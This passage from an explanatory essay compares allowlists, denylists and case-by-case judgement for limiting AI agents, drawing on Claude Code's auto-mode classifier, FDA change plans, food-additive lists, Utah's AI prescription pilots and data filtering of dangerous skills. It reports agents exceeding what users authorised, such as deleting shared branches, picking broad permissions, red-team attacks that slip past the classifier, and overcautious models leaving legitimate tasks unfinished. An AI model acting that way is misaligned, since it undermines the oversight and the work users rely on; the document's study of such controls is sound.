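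Lawmakers can also ban an outcome instead of a particular product. The new rule on intimate images covers apps built to produce such images, as well as any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes. It will therefore apply to image generators that nobody has built yet, although courts will have to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

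Banning outcomes does not help with a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Thierer would let the first cases of such a harm happen and then respond to them, which is tolerable only if those cases are small. His exception for precaution does not fully solve the problem, because it relies on a benefit-cost analysis, which needs estimates of how likely and how large the harm is. Without those estimates, the technology goes ahead under his burden of proof.

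## The case for short lists with case-by-case judgement between them

Supporters of the third view would list only what is clearly safe or clearly forbidden, and have a person or a model judge everything else. Based on the earlier arithmetic, this is worthwhile only if the judgements are accurate and cheap, and an agent may need thousands of them a day.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers set it in advance, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because a court decides afterwards whether a driver met it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer before any case arises. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what the law requires of them and courts have to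 apply it to what they did.

It follows that rules pay when cases are frequent and alike. Let W be the extra cost of writing a rule and d the extra cost of judging one case under a standard. The rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases, n, satisfies

n > W / d.

Suppose a developer needs an hour, worth $60, to write and test a precise rule about one kind of command. Without the rule, a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each request, which costs 50 cents. The rule pays for itself after 120 requests. An agent might read files 120 times in a morning, so a rule for reading files is worth writing. It might delete a shared database once a year, and whether to allow that will depend on which database it is and who asked.

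Kaplow was writing about people applying the law. If a model can judge a request for half a cent, the same $60 rule pays for itself only after 12,000 requests. Cheap automated judgement therefore makes fewer rules worth writing, as long as the model judges well.

Two of Kaplow's other points favour rules. First, people are more likely to do what the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. Second, the choice between rules and standards is separate from the choice between simple and detailed law. A rule can have many exceptions, all decided in advance, so an administrator whose allowlist blocks too many harmless commands may only need more precise entries.

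### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, the programming agent from the earlier examples, has a setting called auto mode that combines short lists with a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version.

Claude Code applies fixed rules first. It refuses any command that the user or the user's company has forbidden. A built-in list then allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users' own allow rules still apply, except those broad enough to let the agent run any code.

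Claude Code also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without further checks. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of these files, so they can inspect and undo an edit. They can therefore repair nearly all of the damage from a bad edit, which makes H small in the earlier cost rule.

Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block an action. This covers most shell commands, visits to web pages, the use of outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The classifier compares the action with a set of block rules, then a set of exceptions, then what the user asked for.

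There are more than 20 block rules by default. They cover actions that:

- destroy data or send it outside the organisation
- weaken security, for example by switching off logs
- rely on code or services that the agent has no reason to trust
- skip a review or interfere with other people's work

The exceptions are narrow. One lets the agent install libraries that the project's files already list as necessary. Auto mode may therefore allow or block `pip install requests`, which an allowlist refused and a denylist permitted in the first example, depending on whether the project lists `requests`. Similarly, the agent may push code to its working branch, but a block rule covers pushing directly to the team's shared main branch.

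Reading the user's intent is the hardest part. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete a batch of branches from a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so the classifier's instructions treat the deletion as unauthorised. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. A fixed list could forbid or allow all such deletions, but it could not distinguish those the user had requested from those the agent had guessed at.

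Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the explanations and files, it did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the actions, but it then blocked things users had plainly requested.

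A separate check applies when one agent hands part of its work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if a user had written them, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the real user's request, and reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back.

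When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts a person. If nobody is available, the program stops.

### How often auto mode is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If the first stage flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and can allow it. Anthropic tested the first stage alone and then both together.

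| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Wrongly permitted | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Wrongly permitted | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrongful blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Suppose a wrongful block costs $1 in delay and a wrongful permit costs $1,000 in repairs. Over 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces wrongful blocks from 850 to 40, which saves $810. It also makes each dangerous attempt about 10 percentage points more likely to succeed, which adds about $104 to the attempt's expected cost. The second stage is therefore worthwhile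 if the agent makes fewer than about eight dangerous attempts for every 10,000 harmless actions. If a wrongful permit cost $10,000, that limit would fall to about one.

The limit of 20 blocks gives Anthropic another reason to keep wrongful blocks rare. An agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit after about 235 actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

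The 17% figure matters most for safety and is also the least certain. The classifier permitted about nine of the 52 dangerous actions. The true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% because the sample is so small. The figure is a share of dangerous actions, not of all actions, so the overall risk also depends on how often the agent attempts a dangerous one.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly rated the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, not agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode was much safer than running an agent with no checks, but arguably less safe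 than having a person carefully read every request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, ran artificial attacks against the classifier to find its weaknesses. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

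Apollo had kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic. Of these, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. Because the attacks were deliberately difficult, the 7% does not measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary work, and it cannot be compared directly with the earlier 17%.

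Evidence from ordinary work is less clear. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions in which a person approved the actions. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic also tested auto mode against 1,053 human reviewers, who blocked far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

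A test by another company, Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's newer models resisted almost all the attacks without it. None of 720 attempts to hijack the models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded on average even with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic has also lengthened its denylist. In the March version, a clear request from the user could justify an action that would otherwise be blocked. By August it had added "hard denies", which the classifier is designed never to approve, even when the user asks. They cover sending code or passwords outside the organisation, and companies can add their own. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

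### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has a comparable arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer generally needs a new application when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers often want to retrain AI devices on new data, and a new application each time would be slow. They can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application, which lets the FDA approve a range of future changes along with the device.

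The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model and test the result, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the changed device passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. If the device fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it should not make the change. The FDA issued a new version in August 2025 with the same basic structure.

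One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects real emergencies as well as the original did, within a stated margin. In one scenario, the retrained software meets both conditions and the manufacturer releases it. In another, the manufacturer finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no test for predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before marketing that ability.

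A plan for software that analyses photographs of skin can cover new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but it does not then cover heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients to use without a doctor. The manufacturer must also evaluate each change by the method set out in the plan. If a manufacturer of software for setting ventilators makes a change that its plan allows, but judges the results against a different reference from the one it promised to use, it needs a new application.

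The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If each update were allowed to detect up to two percentage points fewer emergencies than the version before it, the device could be ten points worse after five updates without failing a test. Comparing each version with the original prevents this gradual decline.

A retrained AI model could likewise stay on an allowlist as long as it passes the agreed tests and keeps the same purpose.

 

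*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease, updated it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, on data from patients whose records were not used in the retraining. It also had to do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

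These plans leave less to judgement than auto mode does. The FDA makes most of its judgements in advance, and a significant change outside the plan has to wait for another decision. Like drug-style approval, the plans also work best for products with a fixed purpose, because the FDA thinks most changes to a device's purpose would be hard to assess beforehand.

The FDA has nevertheless preferred change control plans to a broader exemption. In April 2026 it refused a request to exempt some radiology AI software from premarket review. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency was concerned about uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency suggested change control plans as a way to achieve some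 of the exemption's aims.

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers could not identify why. One possible reason is that the plans cover too few kinds of change. In 2024, BioWorld reported that two trade associations had criticised the narrow range of changes allowed in a related FDA draft covering all types of device.

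### Predictability, audits and shared mistakes

Critics of case-by-case judgement object that nobody can predict the decision. A developer can read an allowlist and know that `npm test` will run overnight. A classifier may allow the same command in one session and block it in another because the user worded the request differently. Kaplow's point about information that is easy to get applies here, since people plan better around limits they can look up.

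Supporters reply that the lists still settle the most common cases, and that users can read the block rules and change them. They add that a wrongful block does little harm when the agent can try another route. Manufacturers can ask the FDA for its opinion on a proposed plan before they apply, which is similar to getting an advance ruling. These replies are weaker for work that must finish on time, where a company may reasonably prefer a longer allowlist that it has tested.

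A classifier is also harder to audit than a list. An inspector can read a list line by line, but has to measure a classifier's errors on a sample of cases, and the most useful cases are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test its classifier on, because it had to wait for Claude to attempt something dangerous and for somebody to notice. It also ran that test on its own product. Supporters can answer that a written list does not come with an error rate, whereas an auditor can give a classifier the same cases after every update to see whether it has improved.

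That answer requires access to the evidence, but the public documents on change control plans for FDA-cleared devices are often incomplete. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the public documents for 34 radiology devices on an eight-point scale. The average score was five, and some scored zero. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or the conditions that would trigger retraining. The review recommends making standard reports a condition of approval.

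Even counting the plans is difficult. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among devices authorised in 2024, and the radiology review found 22 among those cleared in 2025. These total 50, more than the 43 that Eglovitch reports for three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary.

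The most serious objection is that reviewers may share mistakes. If two independent reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions, both will miss only about 3%. If they miss the same actions, the second reviewer adds nothing. Anthropic's classifier reviews the work of another Anthropic model, and the two may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. The classifier also serves a very large number of users, so one misunderstanding about consent can recur in all their sessions, while a thousand human reviewers would at least make different mistakes.

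Withholding the agent's explanations and reading material from the classifier reduces this risk, because a planted instruction that misleads the agent does not reach the classifier directly. But both still read the same words from the user, where most of the known misses arose. Supporters also point out that lists have shared mistakes too. If a software company leaves a dangerous command off the denylist it ships, every customer has the same gap. The company can at least correct a shared mistake for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's tests.

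Hard denies offer more protection against the worst errors because they apply even when the classifier misunderstands what the user wants. The classifier still has to recognise that an action falls into a forbidden category, so companies with the most to lose need limits that do not depend on a model, such as an agent account without the password to the main database. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

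## Can the permitted actions be written down?

A limit that does not depend on a model's judgement needs a list of permitted actions. Someone has to think of each action, check that it is safe and revise its entry when the work changes. This effort is worthwhile only if the entry is used often enough.

Let n be the number of requests that an entry lets through before it goes out of date, and W the cost of writing and maintaining it. With p, B and H as before, but now for the items the entry covers, adding it to a default-deny list is worth

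n[(1 − p)B − pH] − W.

Suppose that checking a library and adding it to the list takes an hour, worth $60, and that the check lowers the chance of malicious code to one in 100,000. Each installation is then worth about $4.90, so a team recovers the $60 at the 13th installation, or in 13 days if its agents install the library once a day. If an agent needs a different library for every task, no entry is used often enough to recover its cost. The administrator could write one broad entry for all libraries, but the chance of malicious code would then return to one in a thousand and each installation would lose about $5.

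### Additives and pesticide residues

The European list of food additives approves each additive only for particular foods, usually up to a maximum level, so the number of possible entries grows quickly. Manufacturers may put up to 600 milligrams of the sweetener aspartame in a litre of reduced-sugar soft drink and up to 5,500 milligrams in a kilogram of sugar-free chewing gum, but neither entry lets a baker add it to ordinary bread. The list covers roughly 300 additives and 150 kinds of food, which makes about 45,000 possible pairs, and any pair not on the list is forbidden.

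Lawmakers kept the work manageable partly by writing broader entries for the safest substances. Manufacturers may use a large group of additives in many foods without a numerical maximum, as long as they add no more than they need. The remaining work is manageable because foods change slowly and every manufacturer in the European Union can use the same entry for years, which makes n in the formula very large.

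Japan instead applies a default limit to any pair of pesticide and crop that has no limit of its own. Before 2006, officials could generally do little about residues in such cases. Since 29 May 2006, nobody may sell food containing more than 0.01 parts per million of the pesticide. The health ministry based this limit on a daily intake of 1.5 micrograms, which it considered unlikely to harm anyone. A person would have to eat 150 grams of food at the limit each day to reach that intake. The ministry also set provisional limits for more than 700 chemicals, largely by borrowing from international standards and other countries' rules, so it did not have to study every pair from scratch.

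The uniform limit permits a small amount of residue instead of banning it completely. Wind can carry traces of a pesticide from a neighbour's field, and a complete ban would make the crop unsaleable as soon as a laboratory could detect them. The limit still wrongly blocks some food. A residue of 0.02 parts per million may be illegal on one vegetable and well within the limit on a similar one, only because nobody has set a specific limit for the first.

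A developer could give an AI agent a similar allowance where the harm depends on the amount. The agent might be allowed to spend up to $5 with an unlisted supplier, or to read up to ten customer records without approval. An allowance doesn't work for actions that do all their damage the first time, such as sending a password to a stranger or deleting the only copy of a file.

### Listing whatever is already in use

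Governments usually avoid writing most of the list by grandfathering what is already in use. After Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, the US government compiled an inventory of chemicals from manufacturers' reports. The first version, from 1979, is usually put at about 62,000 chemicals. Companies could go on making these without giving the notice that the law required for new ones. A chemical's listing meant that a company had reported making or importing it, not that the government had found it safe. Asbestos was in use at the time, and it took the government until 2024 to ban the last type that American companies still imported.

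The European Union exempted its older foods from approval without needing an inventory of them. A food counts as novel, and so needs approval, if Europeans did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 and it falls into one of ten categories (Vapnek, Purnhagen and Hillel, 2020, *Regulatory and Legislative Framework for Novel Foods*). Chia seeds and noni juice counted as novel, while peanuts, which can kill people who are allergic to them, did not. Some economists object that this approach mainly protects the status quo.

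Grandfathering brings W close to zero and keeps existing foods on sale when the law takes effect, but it does not change p. Long use is good evidence against quick and obvious harms, because people notice when a food makes them ill within hours, but it is poor evidence about a cancer that appears 30 years later. Titanium dioxide, a white colouring, had been in European food for decades when it was moved onto the 2008 additives list with other existing additives. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority re-examined it and could not rule out that it damages DNA, and the European Union banned it from food the next year.

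An administrator can grandfather an agent's existing behavior by recording every command it runs for a month and permitting them all. If the agent sent customer data to an outside service that month, the list now permits that too. The record is also much weaker evidence of safety than a food's history of use. A month may be too short for a rare failure to occur, and the agent may have had more access than it needed throughout.

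### Medicines in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a supervised trial of an AI product. In one trial, a system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew only medicines on an attached list of 192 entries, and bars it from starting a new medicine or changing a treatment plan.

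The entries could be short because a renewal leaves little to specify. The patient photographs the label or the bottle, and the system looks for a more recent prescription in pharmacy records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The list determines which medicines the system can renew, but the system still has to assess whether each patient should have the renewal, and it passes difficult cases to a physician. Physicians were to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they were to check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy, and from then on 5–10% of renewals each month.

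Even this list took work to write and has needed repairs. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Utah doctors and pharmacists then recommended several more removals before the trial began. Once it was running, members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about medicines that were still listed. The Office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed new conditions for other entries:

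- Before each refill of the blood thinner apixaban, the system would ask about bleeding, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90.
- For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure pill, the patient would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These entries were starting to resemble those for European additives, with a condition attached to each use. The original exclusions were also less clear-cut than they looked. The memorandum describes kidney tests as useful for deciding whether to renew metformin, a diabetes medicine on the list.

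According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. It also changed the first stage of review, so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before the system can renew medicines in that group without a physician's prior approval. Under the original terms, 250 patients with allergies could have ended prior review for heart medicines as well.

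The dispute over the trial went beyond single entries. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the Office a letter about the trial signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board wanted the trial halted. The State of Utah described the early data more favourably, saying that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the system was generally too cautious. Too much caution causes wrongful blocks, but here they do fairly little harm because a physician can take over the request.

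A newer trial has a much shorter list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The AI chooses among topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and may not prescribe pills. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

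In Utah's pilot, physicians review the AI's prescriptions less closely as the number of patients grows. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In a second stage of 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The Office describes stricter rules, under which two physicians approve each prescription at first, and physicians and the AI must agree at least 95% of the time before review can loosen.

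The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its exemption for anything outside its written proposal, and all the parties must sign any amendment. That is tolerable for acne creams, which rarely change, but a programmer could not work if every change to the permitted actions needed a signed amendment.

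### Users' rules for coding agents

Claude Code users can write allow rules for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that are nearly as broad, such as `python:*`. That rule permits any command that starts with `python`, and because Python is a programming language, such a command can delete files, send data to a stranger or start almost any other program.

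Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with an allow rule had effectively switched the list off. If they are shares of the rule-writers, just under half had, which is still high for an allowlist.

These users may not have needed such broad rules. Someone in the middle of a project has good reason to write one broad rule, because it takes seconds and stops the interruptions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either run the agent in bypassPermissions or told it not to ask again about a shell command. Garner Health moved all 550 of its employees to auto mode and no longer relies on manually maintained allowlists. These examples show that people do not want to maintain narrow lists, but not that it would be impossible to do so.

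The effect of a command can depend on files that the agent controls, whereas a medicine has much the same effects whoever authorises the refill. For example, `npm test` runs whatever code the project's files define as its tests, so an agent that can edit those files can make the permitted command do something else. An administrator can contain the damage by running the agent on an isolated machine, but the list of commands does not provide that protection.

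Agents that use a web browser have a related problem. A list of permitted clicks would be useless because the same click can open a help page or transfer money. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to a website. Those messages show what the agent is asking the site to do, whichever buttons it pressed. The system depends on information from the people who run the website, so somebody still has to write down what each message means.

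### Permissions for a single task

If nobody can write a good list for all of an agent's work, software might write a short one for each task. In Noyan's test, at most 79% of tasks would have had every permission they needed with the small model, and at most 89% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Real requests may be vaguer than the test's tasks, which a language model generated and experts checked.

Developers can also train the agent to request fewer permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports much better results, with a success rate of 99.27% on 500 tasks.

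On 200 tasks of kinds absent from its training, the trained agent stayed within safe limits in all 1,020 runs, compared with 689 (68%) for the untrained version. The trained agent came from the best of three training runs. On a smaller routine test, it completed 97.6% of tasks safely, while the agents from the other two training runs completed about 86%. The researchers also concluded from the near-perfect scores that their tasks needed to be more varied and difficult.

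Agents often use broad permissions when narrow ones would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the test of 11 models mentioned earlier, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave each model three narrow tools and three broad ones, and checked that any of the six could do the job. The share of cases in which a model used a broad tool too soon ranged from under 10% for the most careful models to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Temporary faults made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 cases, and in another 35 after two narrow tools had failed with errors such as a lost connection. In these scenarios an administrator could have removed the broad tools without making any task impossible, although the agent might have had to retry.

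Other tasks need permissions that are safe only in some contexts. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs network access to look up the weather but should not have it after reading private files. The paper's system checks each action against the task and what the agent has already done. It classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but someone first had to describe the tools and write the rules. When it judged whether to admit tools at all, its best accuracy was 88% on 16 tools. With access to the tools' source code, it found more risks but also blocked more harmless tools.

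A fixed list can interfere with some coding tasks much more than others. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under a strict policy based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Most tasks had few or no blocked actions, while a small number of tasks accounted for most of the blocks. On tasks known to be solvable under the policy, agents succeeded in 66.2% of attempts with no blocked action and 46.7% of attempts with at least one. The policy may not have caused the whole difference, because harder tasks tend to have more blocks and more failures.

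### Why medicines are easier to list than commands

| | Utah renewals | Utah acne treatment | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of things to list | 192 medicines at the start | A small set of skin treatments | Any command a programmer might type |
| Stability of the task | The same medicines for years | The same treatments for years | New commands and libraries with each project |
| What one entry permits | Renewing one medicine as already prescribed | Starting one treatment for milder acne | One fixed command, or nearly anything if it names a programming language |

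The number of entries that a single job needs matters as much as the length of the list. A renewal needs one medicine, so a list that covers 99% of requests serves 99% of patients. If a coding task needs m different commands and each has a probability q of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance that the list covers the whole task is

qᵐ.

If q is 0.99 and m is 100, that is only 37%. The list would have to cover about 99.9% of commands to raise it to 90%.

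Real agents should do better than this. *Permission Denied* found that gaps cluster, and an agent can often reach the same result with a permitted command. But the calculation explains why a programmer with a seemingly thorough list still gets interrupted, and why `python:*` is tempting.

Many agents have jobs closer to Utah's. An agent that handles refunds may need only to look up an order, check its delivery date and repay up to $50. A company could list those actions in an afternoon and use the list thousands of times. It would have much more trouble listing the actions of an agent told to fix whatever customers complain about.

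### What to measure

Existing tests rarely isolate the effect of a list. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, compared 165 tasks that forbade some action or change with 390 that did not. Every model did worse on the restricted tasks, by 8.8 to 20 percentage points. The two sets contained different tasks, so the restricted ones may have been harder for other reasons.

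*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) comes closer by keeping a request the same and changing whether the agent has authority to carry it out. Across six models, agents completed 89.5% of the authorised requests and caused harm in 3.8% of the unauthorised ones. The two safest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both scored 99.1% on safety but left 15.8% and 11.6% of legitimate tasks unfinished. These results measure the agents' own judgement, but a similar design could test a list instead.

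*Ghost in the Context* (2026) calls a policy sound if it permits nothing that the original rules forbid, and complete if it adds no restrictions of its own. Counting finished tasks is not enough for such a test, because a list that includes `python:*` may let every task finish and still be badly unsound.

A company could run the experiment on its own work. It would write a list of narrow entries from one month's tasks, then randomly assign each of the next month's tasks to run with or without the list. It would record how many tasks the agent finished, how many harmful actions the list let through and how many hours people spent adding entries. Leaving one copy of the list unchanged for six months would show how fast it goes out of date. If the agent finished 90% of tasks without the list and 88% with it, and the list needed an hour of upkeep a week, the permitted actions could be written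 down for that job. If the agent finished only 60% with the list, and improved only when somebody added `python:*`, the permitted actions could not be written down, at least as a list of commands.

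## Can a skill be listed in the way an action can?

A developer who cannot list an agent's commands could try to limit what its underlying model can do. Food law restricts additives, which a laboratory can identify in a drink and the manufacturer can leave out of the recipe. A model's skills are harder to separate. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well, and none of them is labelled "virology" or "hacking".

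Developers can restrict a skill in three places, and each allows either kind of list.

| Place | Denylist version | Allowlist version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove documents on forbidden subjects | Train only on documents about approved subjects |
| Trained model | Make the model lose a forbidden skill, which researchers call unlearning | Keep a basic model and add only approved skills |
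| Point of use | Block requests and answers on forbidden subjects | Answer only requests that fit an approved task |

Most developers use denylists, often short ones. The developers of the Beam model, for example, removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from its training text but left filters for individual harms to future versions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

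### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. They first used another model to list keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then kept every training document that contained fewer than two of the keywords, about 92% of the total. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

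The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Resistance to fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, more than ten times what the best protections added after training could withstand.

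Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for 10,000 steps would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the larger obstacle, because experts would have to collect it. The harmless datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

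Filters also misjudge documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's filter found 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If such a filter removed 8% of a collection of 100 million documents, about 4.5 million of those removed would be harmless, and about 70,000 hazardous ones would remain. Wrongful blocks do less harm here than they do for an agent, because a model can usually learn the same ordinary biology from other documents. The 70,000 wrongful permits are more worrying, since large models can learn a lot from a few examples.

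Smaller entries make a skill easier to exclude. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed single words and phrases about it from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest permitted subject, and had no effect on its scores in other sciences.

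### When general skill fills the gap

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a similar approach on a far larger model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and also trained a version without the cuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3, the released model's predecessor.

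The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. They would matter more in an operation with several stages. If an attack required five such tasks in a row to succeed, and each succeeded independently at the test's rates, the chance of completing it would fall from 61% to 35%. The drop would be smaller for an attacker who could retry after a failure.

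*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model received a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the skill to security material scattered through the model's general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

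Ordinary coding probably supplied much of what remained. A model that can read an unfamiliar program, work out why it crashes and test a theory about the cause already has most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. The new model also builds on Kimi K3, so cuts to the later training could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

Maiwald and colleagues measured this kind of recovery directly in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models without any viral proteins and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The largest model's predictions for viral proteins had an average correlation of 0.141 with laboratory results, well below that of an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised the correlation to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap. On a second set of tests, the same permitted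 data closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies, such as producing abusive text, that a model can pick up almost anywhere. Exploiting software seems to lie between the two, because it draws on some specialist facts, which a developer can remove, and on a general ability to reason about code, which a developer wants to keep. The comparison is loose because the biology tests measured knowledge, while Moonshot's test required the model to complete a task.

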